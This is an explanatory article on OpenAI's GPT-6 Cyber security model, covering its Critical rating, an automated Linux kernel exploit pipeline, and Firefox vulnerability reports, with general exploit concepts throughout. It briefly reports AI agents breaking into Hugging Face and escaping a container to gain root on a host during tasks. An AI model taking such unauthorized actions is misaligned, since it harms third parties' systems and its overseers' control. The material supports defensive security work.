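# GPT-6 Cyber: OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model and its "Critical" rating

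## What GPT-6 Cyber is and how it came about

GPT-6 Cyber is an AI model for security research that searches software for flaws an attacker could use, tests whether those flaws are real, and helps to repair them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on November 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained it to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorized. It is a specialized version of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI had released in September. Both are rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. At launch, only a small group of approved security customers could use GPT-6 Cyber because it could also help attackers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity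 flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. OpenAI reported these totals itself, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the severity of the Firefox flaws, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

### Flaws, exploits and defenses

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Most bugs, such as a date printed in the wrong format, don't allow this. An *exploit* is working code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden effect. Developing an exploit can take more work than finding the vulnerability, because an outsider may be unable to reach the faulty code, or a second defense may stop the attack one step later. Of the two headline totals, the Firefox figure counts vulnerabilities, while the Linux figure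 counts only vulnerabilities for which a working exploit exists.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about or have had no time to fix. The name refers to the number of days they have had to respond. Zero-days are especially dangerous for people who run the software because there is no update to install.

Security teams rank vulnerabilities by *severity* to decide what to fix first. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can use it over a network, without a password or any help from the victim, and if the damage is large. Some projects, including Mozilla, use their own verbal grades. OpenAI's capitalized "Critical" rating describes what a model can do, not the severity of a single flaw.

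*Privilege escalation* means starting with limited rights on a system and gaining more. In the local form, an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a machine gains full control of it, called root access on Linux. This is serious even though the attacker needs access first, because almost anyone can hold an ordinary account on a server that many customers share, and elsewhere intruders use such a flaw after getting in another way.

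A *hardened target* is a system with strong, current defenses, unlike a test system deliberately left weak. Firefox and the Linux kernel are both hardened, and Shao notes that developers and security researchers have inspected and tested their code for years. Hardened systems also have layers of defense. A modern browser, for example, runs the code in web pages inside a sandbox, a closed-off area from which that code should not reach the rest of the machine, so an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. In the system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests) for GPT-5.6, an earlier model family from the summer, OpenAI wrote that the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

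### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Larkspur is an invented program that hospitals use to share scanned letters. Each letter has a list of people who may open it, and Larkspur checks the list before showing the letter. But years ago a developer added a preview feature that skips the check.

Discovery comes when a reviewer, human or machine, searches the code for places where the check might be missing and notices the preview. The reviewer only suspects a vulnerability at this point, because another part of Larkspur might block the request first. To test this, the reviewer installs a private copy, makes two dummy accounts, and confirms that the first can preview a letter belonging to the second. This proves that the vulnerability is real, and it is a zero-day because Larkspur's maintainers don't know about it.

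To build the exploit, the reviewer looks for the worst use of the flaw. Still working on the private copy, the reviewer finds that the preview also opens a file of administrator settings, and that anyone who reads this file can take over the whole installation. The flaw therefore allows privilege escalation, which is more severe than the leak of single letters it first appeared to be. Defenders have good reason to do this work themselves, because without the exploit the maintainers might well have given the report the lowest priority.

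Next the reviewer privately sends the maintainers the evidence and usually a date after which the finding will become public. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The maintainers reproduce the problem, write a patch, look for other features that skip the same check, and test that the patch breaks nothing else. Then they publish the new version, and the flaw gets a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the update, and the days after publication can be the most dangerous, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

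According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company used GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model found two unknown vulnerabilities that could be combined to break through one of V8's protective layers. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix under CVE-2026-15903. The same work turned up more than 400 vulnerabilities that could lead to privilege escalation in a popular operating system kernel. In August, OpenAI was still working with partners to disclose and fix them.

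Defenders have to patch a vulnerability as well as find it, which an attacker doesn't, and AI has so far done more to speed up finding than patching, the slower step. In *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI argued that patching had replaced discovery as the bottleneck and that vulnerability reports alone protect nobody. OpenAI sells patching tools, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the shortage of people to do the work is real. The company cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started a program to help such projects, which in its first five days identified hundreds of issues for review and got dozens of patches merged.

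### How a cyber model differs from a general one

Up to and including the exploit, Larkspur's reviewer does what a criminal would do. They differ in whether they have permission and in what happens afterwards, and a model asked for an exploit can't determine either with certainty. This is what *dual use* means in security. Developers of general models deal with it by making them refuse such requests, which also blocks people protecting their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models by August.

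Filters outside the model can block a request, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the difference with an already published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Asked for a demonstration exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With the looser filters that vetted users get, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to go with it, but declined a follow-up request to try the exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for running the exploit on a live server, and tested it on the practice server.

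OpenAI later measured how often several models complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, complied with 1.5 percent of the requests, and with 2.0 percent when the outside filters were relaxed. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0 percent. Loosening the filters therefore makes almost no difference for requests of this kind, and a developer that wants to serve penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack them) has to train a different model. The test is internal and measures only whether a model complies, not whether its exploits work.

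The other ingredient is extra training on security tasks, which has had less consistent results. On ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a specified vulnerability into a working exploit, the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent against 25.95 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber also beat its general counterpart, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym. But it did worse than Sol on an OpenAI test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter, less detailed reports. It also trailed Sol on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing benchmark, under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600 turns. I think it would be too generous to credit specialization with most of the ability these scores measure. A cyber model complies far more often and is better at particular jobs, but much of the rest comes from the general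 model underneath.

### The models of 2026

OpenAI released four cyber models in 2026, each built on a then-current general model. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out on April 14. It refused fewer requests than GPT-5.4 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), added the ability to analyze compiled software, the form in which most programs are distributed. OpenAI planned to give thousands of verified security professionals access to its program for trusted users at the same time.

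OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in two steps. The limited preview, released on May 7 to defenders of critical infrastructure, differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI said it did not expect the preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The full version, released on June 22, added new capabilities, including tracing a flaw through a large codebase and developing and testing a patch for it.

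Two events then shaped GPT-6 Cyber. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while pursuing an assigned task. Riley connects GPT-6 Cyber's training on authorized targets to that incident. In early August, after internal tests and expert assessments of the unreleased Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Axios reported that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made at that point. OpenAI delayed Astra's release.

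GPT-5.6-Cyber came out days later, on August 10, with far fewer refusals and better exploit-writing. OpenAI rated it High, one level below Critical. The company also split Daybreak, its access program for security users, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for exploit development and attack simulation as part of the release.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to develop the series. Shao describes security as a way for OpenAI to sell more to enterprises. In August, the company hired Dali Rajic, who has a background in security software, as chief revenue officer. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Google and Anthropic were offering vetted defenders their own less restricted models.

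GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. It is a general model, not one of the four, but it brought the largest change in the series. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, saying it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The security lab Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

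*OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source who said a few Daybreak Red customers already had GPT-6 Cyber for early testing by September 24. The release six weeks later added the training to stay within authorized targets and, according to OpenAI, did better than Astra on most cyber tasks. But Riley reports that the lab Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, with GPT-6 Cyber stronger on long, multi-step tasks. GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, though most of that jump had already happened in September in a general model that OpenAI was deploying broadly.

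## The Linux kernel run that produced 948 working exploits

On November 4, 2026, the day before it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*. It describes an automated system the company built to find and confirm vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, write exploits and draft patches. OpenAI reported that one run produced 948 vulnerabilities that allow local privilege escalation, and that using the model cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, described the model as unreleased. A day later, OpenAI credited the result to GPT-6 Cyber.

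### Why the kernel

The kernel is the program at the center of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time to all other programs and controls which files each user may open. Exploiting a flaw in a word processor usually gives an attacker only the rights of the person running it, but taking over the kernel gives access to everything on the machine, because the kernel enforces the limits on what users and programs can do.

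Linux runs most cloud servers and, in modified form, every Android phone. It is also hardened against attack, so weak defenses don't explain the 948 exploits. Its source code is public, so agents can read all of it.

The kernel also suits an experiment like this because success is easy to check. A script can run an exploit from an ordinary account and check whether it gains root access, so the system can discard many of its own mistakes before a person has to read them. This matters because language models can write convincing reports of bugs that do not exist. In June, OpenAI described maintainers sifting through thousands of reports, many of them low-quality false positives.

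OpenAI also had practice. By June it had used earlier models to find critical vulnerabilities in the kernel, and to write patches for them.

### From source code to exploit

Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, gives the order of the stages, which an invented flaw can illustrate. Suppose the kernel still contains code for Tern, a network protocol that offices used in the 1990s. When a program closes a Tern connection just as a message arrives, the kernel frees the memory that held the connection but keeps using it. This mistake, called a use-after-free, is common in C, the language used for most of the kernel, because C programmers must manage memory themselves.

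*Scout agents* start with the whole source tree and pick out code that deserves a close look. The kernel has about 40 million lines of code, and reading all of it with equal care would waste most of the money. A sensible scout prefers code that ordinary users can reach and that handles complicated input. It skips code that only an administrator can run, since a flaw there gives an attacker little they don't already have. Tern is a good candidate because any program can open a connection and hardly anyone has looked at the code in years. If a scout wrongly passes over a file, no later agent examines it and the mistake goes unnoticed, so the run can't be used to determine how many exploitable flaws the kernel contains.

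*Analyst agents* read the chosen code and flag suspicious logic as hypotheses, such as "the kernel may release this memory while a message is still using it". Many hypotheses will be wrong, perhaps because a lock elsewhere in the code prevents the two events from overlapping. These errors matter less than they would in a report to a maintainer, since the next stage tests each hypothesis.

During *validation*, triage systems try to trigger each hypothesized flaw inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that the operator can crash and delete. For Tern, this could mean opening and closing connections while sending messages until the kernel accesses memory it has already released. A hypothesis that never produces the fault is dropped. Real flaws can also fail at this stage, for instance if they depend on hardware that the virtual machine lacks. In OpenAI's run, 1,724 vulnerabilities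 passed validation.

Triggering Tern's flaw might only crash the machine. At the *exploitability* stage, agents try to turn the fault into control. With a use-after-free, this usually means putting data the attacker chose in the released memory, so that the kernel treats it as valid. Leong names two modern defenses the agents faced that make this hard. Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) loads the kernel at an unpredictable memory address each time the machine starts, so the attacker doesn't know where anything is. Supervisor mode execution prevention (SMEP), a processor feature, stops the kernel from running code in memory that belongs to ordinary programs. The agents produced working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 flaws.

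Some of the remaining 776 probably can't do more than crash a machine, but others may be exploitable, and the agents may have run out of budget or approaches to try. A failed attempt is only weak evidence of safety, and becomes weaker evidence as models improve.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that, according to OpenAI, at least 10 of the model's techniques were previously unknown. A technique is a way of using a kind of flaw to get root access, and it can work on many flaws. Fixing Tern would remove one vulnerability, but a technique the model used on Tern might still work on the next use-after-free. To stop a technique, kernel developers usually have to add a general defense. It is hard to prove that a technique is new, though, because criminals and intelligence agencies do not publish theirs.

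Finally, at the *patch generation* stage, agents draft a repair. For Tern, the patch would make the kernel keep the memory until it has dealt with the last message. Anyone can test the patch by applying it and rerunning the exploit. People then review the candidate patch.

Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, reports that the whole run took 30 hours, though press accounts differ. If 30 hours is right, the system averaged about one exploit every two minutes and spent $40,000 an hour, which implies a great many agents working at once.

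### What the totals count

The agents exploited 55 percent of the vulnerabilities they reproduced (948 of 1,724). These were a promising selection, because a scout that looked for code ordinary users can reach had already discarded many bugs that no attacker could use. The 55 percent is therefore not the share of all kernel bugs that lead to root.

Both totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. A single mistake in the kernel's code can cause several different crashes, and two analysts who approach it from different files may report it as two findings. The standard remedy is to group findings by their underlying cause. If the fix for one finding also stops the exploit for another, the two are almost certainly the same flaw. But if developers copied Tern's faulty lines into five other protocols, analysts could count either one mistake or six places that need repair. Kovacs describes the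 948 as distinct flaws, so the figure is not a count of crashes or exploit attempts, but two careful teams could still reach somewhat different totals from the same findings.

It would be wrong to call all 948 zero-days. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which leaves roughly 630 that were not.

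A flaw can be public and still open to attack. Kernel developers do most of their work on open mailing lists, and automated testing systems publicly post the crashes they find. A crash report for Tern could wait months for someone to address it, particularly if nobody has realized that the crash can be used to gain root access. The fix may also exist in the newest kernel but not yet in the older versions that most servers run. In either case, "known" means that someone has noticed the bug, and a working exploit still adds something.

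The known third should count for less in measuring how well the model discovers flaws, because the model could have learned of those bugs from its training data or from public discussion. Those bugs still count at least as much as the others in measuring danger, since attackers can read mailing lists too.

An "unknown" flaw, meaning one absent from public discussion, may still have been found earlier by someone who kept quiet or reported it privately, possibly OpenAI itself. If the roughly 400 kernel flaws OpenAI was disclosing in August were in Linux, the November run may have found some of them again.

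### What an exploit cost

The run cost about $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 exploits. Kovacs gives roughly $1,280 per exploit, which suggests that the total was slightly above $1.2 million. The total works out to about $700 per flaw the agents reproduced, or about $1,900 per exploit if only the 630 or so for flaws not publicly discussed are counted.

The $1,280 is an average over the whole run, so it includes the cost of fruitless searches by scouts and of exploits that failed. This makes it a fairer measure of the overall expense than the cost of a typical successful attempt would be, though it is less informative about what a particular exploit costs. Some of the 948 were presumably cheap and others very expensive, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker could aim the same agents at a promising part of the kernel and stop at the first success, which might take far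 less than $1,280, but they could also spend far more and get nothing.

Defenders can use these differences between flaws. If a protective setting makes the same agents spend ten times as much to reach root, it is worth turning on, even if they eventually succeed. OpenAI's post treats exploit costs as something defenders can learn from. I expect this kind of measurement to stay useful longer than the headline average, which will be out of date as soon as prices or models change.

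The $1.2 million covers API charges, the fees for using the model. It excludes the salaries of the people who designed the pipeline and the cost of training the model. Computers to run the virtual machines would normally be a separate expense too. An outsider repeating the work would first have to build or buy the harness, and would need access to a comparable model.

It also leaves out the human work that comes after the run. According to the Axios report that Slashdot quotes, human researchers reviewed the Linux findings before reporting vulnerabilities and proposing fixes to maintainers, who then have to review the same material. If each flaw takes one hour of expert time in total, the 948 flaws would take about 24 forty-hour weeks. At four hours each, they would take almost two years. Even at a generous hourly wage, this would cost less than the API bill. But OpenAI can buy more model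 time whenever it wants, while only a few people know a given part of the kernel well enough to judge a change to it.

### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model from the summer, exploited 166 vulnerabilities in the same research harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber's 948 is 5.7 times as many.

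A good harness can greatly improve a model's results by splitting up the work and catching errors. OpenAI kept the harness constant, so the improvement must come from the model or from how much work OpenAI let each model do. A model allowed to do more work will find more flaws even if it is no better at finding them.

Refusals could also account for part of the gap. Sol refused nearly every request in OpenAI's test of advanced attack work, and a request for a root exploit is that kind of request. But refusals can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI can run its own models with fewer restrictions than customers get, and 166 exploits would be a lot for a model that refused nearly everything. Sol is still an awkward baseline. A run with GPT-5.6-Cyber would have better separated differences in ability from the effect of refusals, and a run with GPT-6 Astra would have shown how much the extra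 security training added.

Even if the whole difference is ability, GPT-6 Cyber need not be 5.7 times as good at any one thing. A model has to find a flaw, reproduce it and exploit it, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. If a hypothetical weaker model succeeds 50 percent of the time at each step, it completes all three in 12.5 percent of attempts (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A stronger model that succeeds 90 percent of the time at each step completes all three in 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The stronger model produces 5.8 times as many exploits, though it is less than twice as reliable at each step. In any multi-step process like this one, a moderate improvement in the model can cause a sudden jump in the number of complete attacks.

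Sol was only a few months older than GPT-6 Cyber, so the comparison is probably most important for showing defenders how fast the number of vulnerabilities that models find is growing. OpenAI also lists among its findings that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, which is hardly surprising.

### Which machines are at risk

All 948 exploits require an ordinary account on the machine, so none of them alone lets a stranger on the internet into a server. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System factors in this requirement, so a typical Linux flaw of this kind scores 7.8, which is high but not critical.

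Machines that many customers share are the most exposed. Cloud companies often run software in containers, which keep customers' programs apart but let them use the same kernel. An attacker can use a kernel flaw to break through that separation. SecurityWeek reported in August that OpenAI's agents had escaped a container, gained root on the host machine and moved through the connected systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then added a Linux kernel flaw from the incident to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It recommended patching that flaw by August 30, eleven days before the deadline for a flaw in the container's own software.

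A given Linux machine would not be vulnerable to all 948 exploits, because whoever builds a kernel chooses among more than ten thousand options, and most of the source code is for hardware or features that a particular machine doesn't use. One company's kernel may leave out Tern, while another may include it as a module that loads the first time a program tries to use it. A machine running the second kernel is vulnerable even if its owner has never heard of Tern.

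Other settings determine whether ordinary users can reach the faulty code. A Linux feature called user namespaces lets a program act as administrator inside a private area. This is useful for containers, but it also gives the program access to parts of the kernel that otherwise only a real administrator could use. Some Linux distributions restrict the feature for this reason, and a flaw that needs it may be useless there. Exploits also tend to be fragile, and one that works on a certain build may crash the next because the compiler has arranged the same data differently. An attacker with a capable model could adapt the exploit, but that also takes time and money.

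A defender therefore can't judge the risk to a particular server from the total. A more useful figure would be how many of the 948 exploits work against the major distributions' default kernels with their usual protections turned on. KASLR and SMEP, both standard on modern machines, are a reasonable start, but distributions and phone makers add other protections.

### From candidate patches to merged ones

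The pipeline generated candidate patches, but several reports gave the impression that the kernel was already fixed. Leong wrote that OpenAI had found and fixed nearly 1,000 loopholes, and Fadilpašić's title describes the model as patching them. OpenAI's own title, which refers to a thousand *fewer* paths to root, encourages the same reading.

The developers in charge of the relevant part of the kernel must accept a candidate patch before it becomes part of Linux. They check more than whether it stops the exploit, because a patch can block one route to a flaw and leave another open, or slow down every network connection to prevent a rare error. In the Tern example, keeping the memory longer would stop the attack, but if the kernel then never released it, the machine would slowly run out of memory. A maintainer might also decide that nobody uses Tern any more and delete it.

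Once the maintainers accept a change, it goes into the main version of Linux. Other developers copy it into older versions still in use, distributions build and test new packages, and administrators install them, usually with a restart. The change is public throughout, so releasing hundreds of security fixes also gives attackers hints about flaws in machines that haven't installed them.

OpenAI reports that maintainers are moving quickly to patch the vulnerabilities. This claim comes from the company that sent them the reports, and it may apply to the most serious flaws but not to all 948. Two months earlier, in September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that maintainers could barely keep up. It described a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, that showed a steep rise in the number of kernel flaws with CVE entries.

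The kernel project assigns its own CVE numbers to almost any fix that might affect security, so the thousands of entries in the graph do not represent thousands of ways to gain root access. The count is still a fair guide to workload, since someone had to review each fix. OpenAI's findings added to that workload.

A working exploit and a proposed fix make a report easier to handle than a vague warning. In OpenAI's program for open-source projects, security researchers also remove duplicate findings and patches before maintainers see them. If the kernel reports were prepared equally well, maintainers could plausibly work through them much faster than the reports they usually receive. Much would depend on the quality of the patches, because a maintainer can approve a correct patch in minutes, but fixing a subtly wrong one may take longer than writing a new one.

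Outsiders will be able to check some of OpenAI's claims as the flaws are fixed. While a flaw is secret, they have to take OpenAI's word that the exploit works. Once a fix enters the kernel, the change is public, normally with a note of who reported the problem, and independent researchers can test the old code. They can also count the merged fixes that credit OpenAI, see how many of its patches the maintainers rewrote, and find out which flaws affected systems people run.

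## The 81 Firefox flaws and Mozilla's fixes

All 948 Linux exploits require an account on the machine, but an attacker who goes through a browser only needs someone to open a web page. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. This claim is easier to check than the Linux one because Mozilla rated the flaws' severity and, with each release, publishes a list of the vulnerabilities it fixed and who reported them.

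### What a browser has to defend against

Almost every web page contains code, mostly JavaScript, that the browser runs as soon as the page loads. Someone might have their bank account open in one tab and a recipe site with an advertisement from a company they have never heard of in another. The browser has to run code from all three while keeping the advertisement's code away from the bank's page and the files on the computer.

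Firefox has several layers of defense against this. It checks which site a script came from before letting the script read a page's data. It also runs different sites in separate processes (site isolation), so a script that gets around the first check still can't read the bank's page out of memory. Each of these processes runs in a sandbox and can't open files or start programs itself. It has to send a request to the parent process, a more privileged part of Firefox, which can deny it.

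Mozilla grades flaws by what an attacker could do with them. A *critical* flaw lets an attacker run code and install software on the victim's computer, and requires only that the victim browse normally. A *high* flaw also requires only normal browsing, but it lets the attacker steal sensitive data from sites in other windows, or insert data or code into those sites. For example, an advertisement might read a bank balance open in another window. Flaws that would otherwise be high or critical are *moderate* if they only work in unusual configurations or require the victim to take complicated or unlikely steps. *Low* flaws are minor problems, such as a page that can crash the browser.

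### What OpenAI sent to Mozilla

The 81 reports came with tests, according to Sina's *OpenAI迄今最强网络安全模型！GPT-6 Cyber正式发布* (2026), and with suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

The tests matter because browser flaws can be hard to judge from a description. Firefox has a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns frequently used JavaScript into fast machine code. Suppose a script keeps a list of ten numbers. Each time the script reads an entry, Firefox normally checks that the entry exists. If the compiler determines that the script can only read those ten entries, it leaves out the check to save time. But if the compiler is wrong, a malicious script can read entry 5,000 and get whatever Firefox has stored at that place in memory, or overwrite it.

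An engineer with only a written description of this flaw may have to study the compiler for hours to see whether the mistake can happen. A test is a short script that triggers the mistake. The engineer runs it in a special build of Firefox that stops at the first illegal memory access, and usually knows within minutes whether the report is right. Mozilla can also keep the script to catch any later change that reintroduces the flaw.

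A test only has to trigger the fault. Mozilla generally assumes that an attacker could exploit memory corruption with enough effort, so a flaw can get a high rating even if no one has written an exploit.

OpenAI also reported that the model showed 30 known issues to be more severe than previously thought. Mozilla already knew about these issues, so they don't count as discoveries, but a low rating could have left them unfixed for years.

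### Matching 81 flaws to 41 credits

Mozilla released Firefox 159 on October 27, nine days before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber. The release fixed 167 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 108 high, 52 moderate, 7 low and none critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Mozilla's advisory reportedly credits OpenAI with 41 of the 167, without naming a model. The title of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) nevertheless attributes all 167 to OpenAI's AI.

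OpenAI's total is 40 higher than its reported credits in Firefox 159. The most likely reason is that Mozilla spread the fixes over several releases. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published two weeks earlier, credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting at least six high-severity flaws. Five of them are in the parts of Firefox that run JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for code in web pages), and two of those five are mistakes by a JIT compiler. If all six belong to the same campaign, the two releases account for up to 47 of the 81 flaws.

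More of the fixes could be in Firefox 160, released on November 10, or Firefox 161, released on November 24. EconoTimes wrote on November 7 that Mozilla had begun distributing updates, which is consistent with more fixes coming later. The small updates in between credit no flaws to OpenAI. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) lists one high-severity flaw and its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) lists two, all reported by Mozilla itself. Mozilla may also still be working on some of OpenAI's reports. Some flaws may have existed only in test versions of Firefox, and flaws removed before a release don't normally appear in an advisory.

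Grouping several bugs under one CVE number probably explains less of the gap. Mozilla used to group many memory-safety bugs this way, and secualive.jp's *CVE 2026 12326* links one such number, from Firefox 152, to 50 separate bugs. But Mozilla did this with bugs it had found internally, and had stopped by Firefox 158. Two of OpenAI's reports could still share a cause and a fix, and so look like one finding.

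Subtracting 41 from 81 also assumes that all 41 came from GPT-6 Cyber and that Mozilla rated all of them high. Either assumption could be wrong. In its August 18 advisory for Firefox 154, Mozilla (2026) credited Burnett with finding flaws in the JavaScript and WebAssembly engine. This was more than a month before the first reports of customers testing GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI was finding serious Firefox flaws by other means, and some of the October credits may come from an older model or from Burnett's own work.

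Outsiders can use the credits in Firefox 160 and 161 to count the OpenAI reports Mozilla had fixed by late November. Linking those reports to a model will take longer because Mozilla keeps security bugs private until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Once Mozilla opens the bugs, outsiders can see when each report arrived and what evidence came with it, but they will learn which model found the flaw only if the reporter named it.

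### How Mozilla handles the volume

Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), so the number rose by 90 in two weeks, more than doubling. OpenAI's 41 credits would explain less than half of that. The end of grouping can't explain the increase, because Mozilla counted both releases the new way.

Three days before OpenAI's announcement, Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that Mozilla itself uses frontier language models to find and fix security bugs. They don't mention OpenAI. They also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because software makers don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover internally. A company that lists every flaw can therefore look less secure than one that fixes the same flaws without listing them.

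Mozilla has released new versions more often since September. Firefox 158, 159, 160 and 161 came out two weeks apart, so a fix that just misses one release can ship two weeks later. The shorter schedule helps with a large batch of reports, but the release dates don't show how long Mozilla's engineers took to handle each of OpenAI's reports. Working that out would require the dates in the private bug reports.

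By then, Mozilla had been working with AI-found bugs for most of a year. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes its first attempts, in which engineers asked older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities. The models raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's later system puts a harness around the model, and Mozilla advises other projects to start with simple instructions that tell the model to look for a bug in a specific part of the code and build a test case that proves it. As in OpenAI's Linux run, the tests weed out most false alarms before an engineer sees them.

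Mozilla also plans to have models examine each change to Firefox as developers submit it, according to Cyber Security News' *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos*. This should be the easiest time to deal with a flaw, because the developer still remembers the code, no user has installed it, and no advisory is needed.

### Earlier finds by Claude models

GPT-6 Cyber was at least the third AI model to find a large number of Firefox flaws in 2026. Anthropic started with its Claude Opus 4.6 model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. That is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. That year's high-severity total must therefore have been a little over 70,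 which is fewer than the 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found.

Anthropic submitted 112 reports, which yielded those 22 vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Most of the other reports described ordinary bugs, which are useful to know about but still take engineers' time. OpenAI's figure of 81 includes only reports that received a high rating. Judging how much sorting Mozilla had to do would also require the number that received a lower rating or none.

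SecurityWeek reported that in April Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic was offering only to selected organizations. The model helped Mozilla find and fix 271 bugs in Firefox 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* gives the ratings as 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity flaws, Mythos Preview 180 and GPT-6 Cyber 81. The conditions differed too much to rank the models by these counts. Opus 4.6 had two weeks, while Mozilla's engineers, who know the code better than anyone outside, ran Mythos themselves. GPT-6 Cyber came last, after Mozilla had fixed the flaws the others found. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate. If Mozilla had already fixed the easier flaws, finding 81 more in the autumn is a better result than the comparison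 with 180 suggests. But Firefox gains new code with every release, so some of the 81 may be in code that didn't exist in April.

A high rating is also common. Mozilla gave it to 64 percent of the vulnerabilities from Opus 4.6, 66 percent of those from Mythos and 65 percent of everything it fixed in Firefox 159.

After the Mythos results, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150* reports. To win, Mozilla has to remove flaws faster than its developers add them, and each new model should eventually find fewer than the last. Another 81 serious flaws six months later suggest that Firefox hadn't reached that point, but they don't refute Holley, who said only that defenders had a chance.

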